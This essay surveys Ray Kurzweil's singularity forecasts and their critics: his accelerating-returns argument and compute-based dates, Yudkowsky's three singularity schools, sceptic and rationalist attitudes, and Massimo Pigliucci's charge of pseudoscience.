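# Sceptics, the Singularity and Ray Kurzweil's Record as a Forecaster

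## What Kurzweil predicted and who the sceptics are

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has argued since the 1990s that technological progress speeds up according to a general law. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and a "singularity" to follow around 2045, meaning a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life beyond present understanding. Some people who make a practice of testing extraordinary claims have attacked these forecasts, while others are among their supporters.

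Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, made his name with machines that recognise patterns. In 1974 he founded a company to develop software that could read print in any normal font, when scanners could read only a few. Two years later he unveiled a reading machine for blind people, as big as a table top, that scanned a page and spoke it aloud. Stevie Wonder became the first customer, and a later conversation between the two men led to the Kurzweil K250, a 1984 synthesizer that imitated a grand piano and other acoustic instruments. A commercial speech-recognition program followed in 1987. President Clinton awarded Kurzweil the National Medal of Technology in 1999, and Google hired him in 2012 to work on making computers understand ordinary language.

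The forecasts come mostly from four books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) is part history of artificial intelligence and part prediction, with essays by other researchers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains the 2045 date and the fullest case for it. That case rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. Many of the forecasts name a year, so other people can check them, and those who have done so give Kurzweil accuracy scores ranging from 7% to 86%.

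The 2029 date is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was not general because it could only play chess. There is no agreed test for when a machine has become general. Kurzweil relies on the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without seeing either, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The test's difficulty depends greatly on who judges and for how long, since a program that fools a casual questioner for five minutes may not fool an expert for two hours.

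### Three meanings of "singularity"

The term "singularity" predates Kurzweil's use of it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who did more than anyone to popularise the term before Kurzweil, pointed out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of minds greater than human ones.

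By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" in enough different ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted the uses into three schools. He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he founded, published the result on its blog as "Three Major Singularity Schools".

Kurzweil belongs to the school of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological change leads to faster change, so people are wrong to expect the future to bring roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

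Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the *event horizon*, after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which no light can escape. Humans have always been the cleverest things on the planet, and every invention so far has come from a human brain. On this view, once technology produces something cleverer, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. Vinge wrote of a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it with the step from animals to people, who can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error in the world. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond this point, just as nobody could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing chess as well as it does.

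The third school expects an *intelligence explosion*, a term from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

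Yudkowsky models his strong version of the intelligence explosion on a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing if each split atom splits, on average, more than one other. Suppose that each improvement to a machine's intelligence makes possible *k* further improvements of about the same size. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the total, including the first, approaches ten. If *k* is 1.1, the series has no upper limit, and growth continues until it reaches a physical one. Much of the disagreement about an explosion is over whether *k* would exceed 1 and, if it did, whether it would stay above 1 once the easy improvements had been made.

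Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. Nobody can see that far if Vinge is right, and if Good is right, machines would be doing the design work at the speed of transistors, so progress would outrun any trend that human engineers had set. The conflict between Vinge's and Good's claims seems milder, since a person can expect a sudden rise in machine intelligence and still not know what comes after it.

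Vinge's essay shows how easily the meanings get mixed. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, which is an argument from accelerating change. Like Good, he expected superhuman minds to build better ones on ever shorter timescales, and he thought people could not predict what would follow. He also described how this might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the early 1990s might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain it, and nothing would ever "wake up".

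Some people accept one meaning of "singularity" and reject another. Massimo Pigliucci (2011), a philosopher at the City University of New York, attacked Kurzweil's version in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. A reader whom he addressed as Luke commented that a "Kurzweilian singularity" held little interest, but that an intelligence explosion deserved to be taken very seriously. Pigliucci replied that he could not see how there could be an explosion without accelerating change. He was partly right, since an explosion would itself be a rapid acceleration. But Good's argument begins with a machine that somebody has managed to build, and does not depend on whether progress in the preceding centuries followed an exponential curve, a straight line or no pattern at all, so Luke could reject all of Kurzweil's graphs and still accept Good's argument.

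Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning of "Singularity", which he blamed on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. In this version, some nerds believe that something enormous is about to happen, and it is all "geek religion". This version contains no argument to assess, though Kurzweil's critics have long made the comparison with religion.

The term is still ambiguous. In December 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) noted that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date. Altman said it was hard to have strong intuitions about what models much smarter than people could do, which is close to Vinge's horizon. He also called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own intelligence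 without human help. This is a newer name for Good's intelligence explosion.

### Sceptics and rationalists

The sceptic movement consists of organisations, magazines, blogs and podcasts that apply scientific scrutiny to paranormal and pseudoscientific claims. Sceptical writers long predate the movement, which became organised in the United States in 1976, when the philosopher Paul Kurtz and the sociologist Marcello Truzzi founded the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal, now the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry. Kurtz (2001), in *My Personal Involvement*, attributed the founding to dismay at a "rising tide of belief in the paranormal" and at the lack of adequate scientific examination of such claims. Similar groups followed around the world. They usually examine astrology, homeopathy, psychics, UFOs and creationism.

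The rationalist community is younger, and it grew out of a concern with artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky's institute, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worked on how to make a self-improving machine safe. After failing for several years to interest many people in the problem, Yudkowsky decided that they needed the basics of good reasoning before they could follow the argument. He began writing essays on those basics for a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he launched the forum LessWrong, which became the community's centre. LessWrong's wiki still divides ideas about the singularity into the same schools, under the names of Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. Sceptics treated the singularity as one more claim to check, whereas the rationalists gathered around a man who already believed in a version of it. Yudkowsky had also worked with Kurzweil directly,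 starting an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with him and the investor Peter Thiel in 2006.

Both groups admire science, distrust intuition and wishful thinking, and spend much of their time on how clever people fool themselves. Their working habits differ more than their values do. A sceptic typically takes a public claim, asks what evidence its maker has, compares the claim with established science and publishes a verdict. Sceptics place the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, and their motto, from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

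Rationalists prefer to give a claim a probability and then revise it using Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the rule takes the odds a person gave before seeing some evidence and multiplies them by how many times as likely that evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence three times as likely if the claim is true changes the odds to 3 to 9, which is 25%. Sagan's motto expresses the same rule in words, since a claim that starts at very long odds becomes probable only with evidence that is far more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

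Debunkers and rationalists respond differently to unproven claims that would matter enormously if true. A debunker who finds no good evidence that machines could end human life can set the claim aside until some appears. A rationalist who gives the same claim a 10% chance of being true may think it the most urgent question there is.

They nevertheless had people in common. Pigliucci ran a blog called Rationally Speaking, and in 2010 he and Julia Galef began hosting a podcast of the same name, which she hosted alone from 2015 until 2021. Galef joined the board of the New York City Skeptics in 2010. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, an offshoot of Yudkowsky's institute that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, and in 2015 the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry elected her a fellow. In a blog post, *LessWrong on morality and logic*, Pigliucci (2013) called the singularity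 and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience" and admitted in the same paragraph that two of his collaborators were fans of LessWrong or heavily involved with it. He then agreed with most of an essay by Yudkowsky on ethics.

Kurzweil's sceptics fall into three main groups. Pigliucci and others like him consider the singularity pseudoscience, meaning claims presented as science without the necessary theory or evidence. Others, such as the commenter Luke, reject Kurzweil's version but still take seriously the prospect of machines far more intelligent than humans. A third group, which includes the economist John Quiggin, disputes the growth curves and the dates. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) republished a 2005 review of Kurzweil with the remark that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away.

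## Kurzweil's argument that progress accelerates

Kurzweil's sceptics are all responding to much the same argument. It begins by explaining that people expect too little change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, called this outlook the "intuitive linear" view and found it even among expert forecasters. A favourite example became the human genome. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, recalled that biochemists in 1990 doubted that anyone could sequence it in fifteen years, since they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At that speed the work would have taken 10,000 years, but sequencing kept getting faster and cheaper, and the project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

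A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it grows by the same percentage in every period. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Each column below starts at 2.

| Step | Linear (add 2) | Exponential (double) | Double exponential (square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
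| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | 4,294,967,296 |

In the last column, the number of doublings per step goes from one to two, four, eight and sixteen. Even ordinary exponential growth is easy to miss at first. Kurzweil illustrated this with a lake on which lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they have covered the whole lake and killed the fish.

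### From S-curves to an exponential

Kurzweil accepted that no single technology grows exponentially for ever. A paradigm, his term for a particular method of solving a problem, improves slowly at first, then fast, and then levels off as it nears its limits, so a graph of its performance is S-shaped. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that this levelling off creates pressure for a replacement, which by then usually has a niche market. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes to get more computing for their money until they could shrink them no further. Transistors, which already had a market in portable radios, then took over. Each new S-curve is steeper and reaches higher than the one before, so the overall trend can keep rising exponentially even though each curve flattens.

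Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought after adjusting for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and the trend began decades before anyone made a chip. In the 2001 essay, he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth paradigm.

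Kurzweil attributes the exponential line over the curves to feedback, which is the core of his law of accelerating returns. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used each generation of computers to design the next. Improvements also multiply one another. As Kurzweil wrote in his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive." If a circuit runs twice as fast and its processor gets twice as much done per cycle, the gain is fourfold.

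The 2001 essay turns this into a simple model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Knowledge therefore grows faster the more of it there is, which produces ordinary exponential growth. He then added *N*, the amount that people spend on computation, which rises as computers become more useful. If *N* grows exponentially and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *N* × *V*, the result is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay has its brackets in the wrong place and would give slower growth, but the equations do lead where Kurzweil said they did.)

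The 49 machines seemed to fit a double exponential. By Kurzweil's reckoning, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. The growth rate rises much more slowly here than in the table, but over decades this acceleration makes a large difference. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he estimated that a dollar bought a billion times as much computation as when he was an MIT student in the 1960s, sharing a computer that took up half a building. He expected the next billionfold gain to take only 25 years.

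The model shows what follows if knowledge and spending grow in these ways, but it gives no independent reason to expect that growth to continue. Quiggin and other critics of the curves focus on whether knowledge and spending have grown in these ways so far.

### Six epochs and the milestone charts

Kurzweil's law covers far more than computers, because he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution by faster means. *The Singularity Is Near* divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which uses the previous epoch's way of handling information to create a new one:

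1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. **Biology.** Living things store it in DNA.
3. **Brains.** Animals store and process it in patterns of neurons.
4. **Technology.** People put it into hardware and software.
5. **The merger of technology and human intelligence.** The singularity begins here.
6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute.

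The first four epochs describe the past and the last two are forecasts. To connect them, Kurzweil drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each division represents a tenfold change, and the milestones lie close to a straight line.

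Anyone can get a tidy line by choosing suitable events, so Kurzweil repeated the exercise with fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The events on these lists formed a thick band with the same slope as the original line. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped overlapping events from the lists into 28 clusters and found the same pattern. This reasonably answers the suspicion that Kurzweil picked milestones to fit, although all fifteen compilers could share a tendency to remember recent events in more detail.

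Kurzweil concluded from such charts that the rate at which new paradigms arrive doubles every ten years, much more slowly than computer power, which doubles yearly. This led him to his most quoted figure, that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. The total is close to that if every decade counts at the speed reached by its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the total is nearer 15,000. Nobody has a standard measure for a year of progress. Computer speed per dollar is much easier to measure, and Kurzweil used it to calculate his dates.

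### From a price trend to a date

To turn a trend in computing into a forecast about minds, Kurzweil needed to estimate how much computing a brain does. In his 2001 essay, he assumes that most of this computing takes place in the connections between neurons, and multiplies 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection.

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

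Kurzweil considered this estimate "conservatively high". His formula for the price trend gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000. To reach 2 × 10¹⁶, that figure must grow eight-million-fold, which takes 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in 2023, the year given in the essay. Continuing the curve, Kurzweil calculated that one cent would buy the same power around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the power of ten billion brains around 2049.

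The forecast also relies on a favourable assumption about the type of calculation. From 2000 onwards Kurzweil counted the operations of neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells, and estimated that these cost at least 100 times less than conventional calculations. He estimated that this brought the forecast date forward by about six years.

The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, and Kurzweil's reply to this is one of the strongest parts of his case. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tiny tubes inside neurons perform quantum computing, which would make the brain far more powerful than a count of its connections implies. Kurzweil saw no evidence for this, but he calculated that if the brain computed a thousand times as much as he thought, his date would slip by about 9 years. A millionfold error would delay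 it by 17 years, and a billionfold error by about 24. While a trend doubles every year or faster, even a huge mistake about the target causes only a modest delay. The forecast is also sensitive to the trend itself, because every extra month in the doubling time adds up over dozens of doublings.

By 2005 Kurzweil had settled on a lower figure, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as enough to reproduce what the brain does without simulating every neuron in full detail. He expected supercomputers to reach this around 2010 and a $1,000 machine around 2020. A separate estimate of memory gave a similar date. An expert in a field such as chess knows about 100,000 patterns, and if these make up 1% of what a person knows, the total is ten million patterns. Storing them at a million bits each would take 10¹³ bits, which he expected to cost $1,000 by about 2018.

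### The software and the year 2045

Kurzweil held that machine intelligence would require software as well as fast hardware. He thought the most promising way to get that software was to reverse-engineer the brain, which means finding out how each region works and reproducing its methods in a computer. He argued that this is easier than the brain's complexity suggests, because the genome that specifies its initial design contains no more than about 100 million bytes once repetition is removed. A fully formed brain holds far more information, but much of it comes from repeated patterns and from experience.

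He also relied on an exponential trend in brain scanning, whose resolution was doubling every year in 2005. Researchers then had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Kurzweil expected effective models of all of them by the mid-2020s and a machine that passes the Turing test by the end of that decade, which is where the 2029 date comes from. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he likewise explained the gap of nearly ten years after 2020 by saying that the hardware would be ready before anyone had finished working out the brain's methods.

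The software step is less secure than the hardware step. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by the research group AI Impacts, objects that Kurzweil showed brain science growing quickly without showing that it would grow quickly enough. Sharper scans and larger databases do not measure how much remains to be understood, so the software step has no equivalent to the count of 23 doublings. The 2001 essay mentions another route, in which engineers train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's books, journals and other writing. This route does not require a map of the brain, and it is much closer to how companies later built language models.

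Once machines matched people, Kurzweil thought they would soon overtake them. Electronic circuits are far faster than neurons, and a skill that one machine has learned can be copied to millions of others, while every person has to learn French from the beginning. Machines could also redesign themselves, as Good had argued. But Kurzweil derived the date of the singularity from the price of computing, in four steps:

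1. The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, and he expected $1 trillion by 2030, enough to buy a billion $1,000 computers a year.
2. In the early 2030s each of these would perform at least 10¹⁷ calculations a second, so a year's production would come to at least 10²⁶.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶. Industry would therefore be adding the computing power of the whole human race every year.
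4. By the mid-2040s a single $1,000 computer would reach 10²⁶, and a year's production would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together.

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he judged that the fourth step would expand human intelligence enough to count as a singularity and that the third would not. AI Impacts noted that he gave no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billionfold advantage rather than at equality. Forecasters can use the price trend to predict when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but how much computing would transform human life is a matter of judgement. The publisher's summary of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* describes human intelligence as growing only a millionfold by 2045.

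The 2045 date also depends on the double exponential. Between 2020 and 2045, the power of a $1,000 computer has to rise from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ calculations a second, which is about 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. If it doubled once a year, it would reach that level around 2053.

### Replies to critics

*The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter of about 60 pages on objections. The most common is that exponential growth always stops. Rabbits released in Australia, for example, multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil agreed that this happens to each paradigm, but argued that the process as a whole draws on its own improving tools and a steady supply of new ideas, which are much harder to exhaust. He accepted that physics sets a final limit. In a Q&A about the book, he put it at 10⁴² calculations a second for a computer that weighs about a kilogram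 and stays cool, which is 10 quadrillion times the power of all human brains combined. Such a distant limit leaves room for growth to continue for a long time, but it is not evidence that engineers will find the next paradigm when they need it.

Others object that nobody can predict inventions. Kurzweil conceded that he could not say which company, product or technical standard would succeed, but compared technology to a gas. A physicist cannot predict the path of one molecule, but can predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas very well, because the differences between molecules average out. Thousands of competing projects, he argued, likewise produce a smooth overall trend, which continued through the wars and the depression of the twentieth century. The comparison explains how such a trend could arise from unpredictable research. However, physicists can derive the behaviour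 of a gas from the motion of its molecules, while Kurzweil's growth rates come from fitting lines to past data.

Another objection is that progress must slow down once it becomes too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil answered that people would have help with the work. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking a thousand times as fast, for whom one year would be like a millennium. They would use the time to make themselves even more intelligent.

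At the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, Kurzweil gave a talk on his critics, which The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, reported live. He began with what he called the "argument from incredulity", in which a critic cannot imagine a machine doing something and concludes that no machine ever will. In reply, he listed tasks that computers had performed after earlier critics declared them impossible for computers. He added that people stop being impressed by an achievement once they understand how it works. According to National Review, whose writer was in the audience, he also promised that a computer would soon be able to tell a cat from a dog, which computers now do routinely.

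The New Atlantis reporter thought that Kurzweil was right about incredulity but was "picking really low-hanging fruit" and had not engaged with his smartest critics. That seems a fair judgement of the talk. Past doubters' mistakes are a good reason not to treat one's own failure of imagination as evidence, but they are no help in predicting whether a machine will do a particular thing by 2029 or by 2129. In another report from the same conference, The New Atlantis raised the harder question of whether reverse-engineering a system by copying it at a very low level would necessarily let anyone understand how it works at a higher one. The National Review writer was more easily persuaded. He arrived at the Summit as a 4 and left as a 6 on a scale from 0 (utter incredulity) to 10 (unquestioning faith).

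## Pigliucci's charge of pseudoscience

In a 2011 essay, Massimo Pigliucci, an evolutionary biologist turned philosopher, accuses Kurzweil of pseudoscience at length. In the subtitle he asks whether Kurzweil is a "visionary genius or pseudoscientific crank", and he concludes that Kurzweil is a crank. He examines a single text, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, in which Kurzweil introduces the law of accelerating returns and the six epochs. He hardly discusses the book's later estimate of the brain's computing power or its calculations behind 2029 and 2045.

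Kurzweil defines the singularity as a time when rapid technological change irreversibly transforms human life. Pigliucci replied that people have already lived through several such times. He gave no examples, but railways and electricity are obvious candidates. He is right about the wording, which sets no threshold for the speed or depth of change, so Kurzweil's supporters could count almost any upheaval as a success. But the objection does little to weaken the forecast itself, because earlier transformations, if anything, make another easier to believe in. It also does not apply to Vinge's and Good's versions, which require a mind greater than any human one, for which there is no precedent.

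### One word for three processes

Pigliucci objected that Kurzweil uses the word "evolution" in three different senses, for the cosmos, living things and technology. Cosmic evolution is change over time. In biological evolution, organisms vary without foresight and some leave more offspring than others. Technological evolution needs designers, who aim at a result, borrow ideas from unrelated machines and abandon bad plans before building anything. A pattern in one of these processes is therefore no reason to expect it in another.

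That defeats any argument from biology to technology, but the two could still grow alike for separate reasons. Savings in a bank and bacteria in a dish are otherwise unrelated, but both grow exponentially because each grows in proportion to its present size. Kurzweil models computing in a similar way. He assumes that knowledge of how to build computers helps people to gain more of it, and his model would work equally well if life on Earth had never evolved by natural selection.

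Pigliucci also denied that biology shows the pattern. Kurzweil had written that exponential growth is "a feature of any evolutionary process", a claim that a single exception would refute. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces best in present conditions, so some lineages stay much the same for millions of years and others, including many parasites, become simpler. Evolutionary theory does not imply that each adaptation brings the next one sooner.

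Pigliucci went further and said there is no scientifically sensible way in which biological evolution has been accelerating over billions of years. He asserted this without going through the possible measures. Kurzweil could answer that complex cells took about two billion years to appear and that later novelties arrived faster. But that answer requires picking out the novelties that led to human beings, and a history of bacteria would look quite different.

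A reader called Dustin, who defended Kurzweil in the comments, conceded the point about biology and relied instead on Moore's law, LEDs and the number of pixels in cameras. This was sensible, since Kurzweil's dates depend on the price of computing and not on biology. But without the biology, the trend goes back only to about 1900, which gives much less reason to expect it to outlast the silicon chip than a record of billions of years would.

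### Milestones and measures

Pigliucci called the chapter's diagrams "simply made up" because they either show no data or line up an arbitrary collection of events. One timeline places the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and rock art in a single series. He also mocked the sources, especially Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, a metaphor Sagan devised to give readers a sense of cosmic time.

"Made up" is unfair to Kurzweil, who took lists that other people had compiled and found a similar slope in all of them. But if all the compilers gave recent events more room, that habit alone could produce the straight line. Suppose a 64-year-old woman lists the turning points of her life, and they fall 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. Each gap between them is half as long as the time since it began, so the points form a straight line on the logarithmic axes of "Countdown to Singularity". At 32 she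 could have drawn the same line, ending 32 years earlier. The line appears because she remembers recent years better than distant ones, not because her life is approaching a singularity.

To rule this out, Kurzweil would need a definition of a milestone that applied as strictly to the Cambrian period as to the 1990s. Without one, the charts are poor evidence that history is accelerating, and Pigliucci's objection to them succeeds. The objection does not affect the graph of 49 calculating machines, which records speeds and prices.

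Pigliucci's stronger objection is about measurement. Kurzweil claimed that the "paradigm-shift rate" doubles every decade, and Pigliucci asked what that could mean. In the philosophy of science, "paradigm shift" is Thomas Kuhn's term for when one scientific framework replaces another, and philosophers understand it fairly well, though they argue about it. Elsewhere it means any big change. Pigliucci doubted that anyone could measure technological change as a whole on one consistent scale, since microprocessor speed, which can be plotted, is only one aspect of it.

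In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan mentioned the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who had concluded that the rate of technological innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on how one measures it. Horgan thought Huebner sounded as "kooky" as Kurzweil. Kurzweil found acceleration where Huebner found a century of decline, and they had no agreed unit of progress to settle the disagreement. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress has the same weakness, but the dates he calculated from computer speed per dollar do not.

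### The universe wakes up

Pigliucci directed much of his scorn at the sixth epoch, in which the universe reaches an "optimal level of computation" and so fulfils its destiny. He asked for whom this level would be optimal and who had set that destiny. He accused Kurzweil of teleology, which means explaining events by a goal towards which they supposedly tend. He compared the epochs with the great chain of being, an old scheme that ranked everything from minerals through plants, animals and humans up to angels and God. In Kurzweil's version, human-computer hybrids and the singularity are at the top.

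Pigliucci is right to object to the word "destiny", which adds nothing that anyone could test. Without it, Kurzweil would still be claiming that machines will leave Earth and turn much of the matter they reach into computers. That physical claim may well be false, but it is not mystical.

The speed of light is another obstacle. Kurzweil called getting around this limit "highly speculative", and Pigliucci replied that it would break a law of nature, the sort of event David Hume called a miracle. The rebuke is fair, but the expansion does not require faster-than-light travel. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so machines moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years, less than 0.01% of the galaxy's age. The limit makes the process slow by human standards and puts the most distant galaxies out of reach, but it does not affect whether a machine will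 match human intelligence by 2029.

Pigliucci also noticed the religious tone of Kurzweil's prose, with its "progressive awakening" and its promise that people will transcend their bodies and control their own mortality. He thought this helps to explain why some people regard the movement as a secular religion. A hope of living for ever is a good reason to check someone's reasoning for wishful thinking, but it is not evidence about what computers will do. Pigliucci also cited failed predictions collected by the journalist John Rennie, and remarked that Kurzweil had written a health book with a proponent of homeopathic cures. These are reasons to trust Kurzweil's judgement less, but they do not weaken arguments that do not rely on it.

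### The Pigliucci paradox

The essay ends with what Pigliucci thought might be a "knock down argument". In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch with colleagues who thought it very likely that the galaxy was full of intelligent life, and he asked where all the aliens were. Even a slowly spreading civilisation would have had ample time to cross the galaxy. Pigliucci applied this reasoning to the singularity. He saw no reason why Earth should be the first place to have one, so he asked why the universe had not woken up already. He suggested calling this the "Pigliucci paradox".

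The argument needs several assumptions. Earlier civilisations must have existed near enough to reach us or be seen by us, a good share of them must have had singularities, and those singularities must have led to expansion on a scale that we could not miss. Suppose that there were *N* such civilisations, and that each independently had a probability *p* of both having a singularity and spreading visibly. The chance that none of them did so is

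(1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one half and *N* is 20, the chance of an empty sky is about one in a million, so the empty sky is very strong evidence against the assumptions. If *N* is 1, the chance is one half. If *N* is 0, the sky is certain to be empty, even if every civilisation that arose would have a singularity.

Nobody knows *N*. Kurzweil had considered Fermi's question in *The Singularity Is Near*, and concluded that there are probably no other such civilisations and that humanity is in the lead. His argument is as valid as Pigliucci's, though its conclusion sounds convenient. The lack of any sign of other civilisations implies that *N* or *p* is small, but not which one.

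A small *p* would not rule out superhuman machines either. A civilisation might build them and stay at home, or spread in ways we would not recognise. The paradox is therefore an argument against the sixth epoch, or against the sixth epoch combined with a crowded galaxy, and has almost no bearing on whether engineers on Earth can build a machine cleverer than themselves.

Our own existence also affects what we should expect to see. If an expanding civilisation had converted our part of the galaxy long ago, humans would probably not exist, so anyone asking the question will be living somewhere that no such civilisation has reached. They might get little warning of one approaching. An expansion at 99% of the speed of light, starting a million light years away, would arrive only about 10,000 years after the first light from it.

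In the comments, Dustin objected that the paradox no more refutes the singularity than Fermi's paradox refutes extraterrestrial life. Other civilisations may be extremely rare, may destroy themselves first, or may think so differently from us that they never develop the necessary technology. Pigliucci had already called Fermi's paradox a serious but not conclusive argument, but he maintained that the reasonable answers to it do not apply to the singularity. If a singularity were that easy, he argued, one would already have happened, and people would have noticed an entire cosmos becoming aware.

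He had a point about some of the answers. Another reader, AlexSL, suggested that nobody may be able to survive a journey between stars, which is much less convincing for machines that are supposed to be vastly more capable than people and need no food or air. But the answer that technological life is very rare applies equally well to machines. A singularity may be easy for a civilisation with computers and still have happened nowhere, because almost no planet produces such a civilisation.

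### The most visible person in the room

One reader thought Pigliucci was right about essentially everything but had argued only against "the silliest person in the room". The reader asked him to address the case for an intelligence explosion instead. To this reader, its conclusion seemed implausible but each step seemed to hold, and incredulity is no argument, "as we know from the creationists". Pigliucci answered that Kurzweil was by far the most *visible* person in the room, with a magazine cover and a forthcoming documentary. A reader called Harry supported Pigliucci, saying that the only faculty debate he knew of in three years at his old university was about *The Singularity Is Near*, with a physicist, a mathematician and two philosophers on the panel.

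This is a good defence of the choice of target. Sceptics examine claims that reach the public, whether or not the best advocate is making them. But a refutation of Kurzweil does not extend to people who argue from different premises. A reader called Ian made this point, adding that he had no objection to criticism of Kurzweil. Pigliucci replied "point taken", but he also told Ian that all three schools of the singularity seemed "nuts" to him, for slightly different reasons.

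The essay mostly doesn't address the version of the singularity based on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which the philosopher David Chalmers defended at the time in *The Singularity*. Pigliucci said he was equally unimpressed by Chalmers and would answer him in an academic publication. That answer, *Mind uploading* (Pigliucci, 2014), is about transferring human minds to computers.

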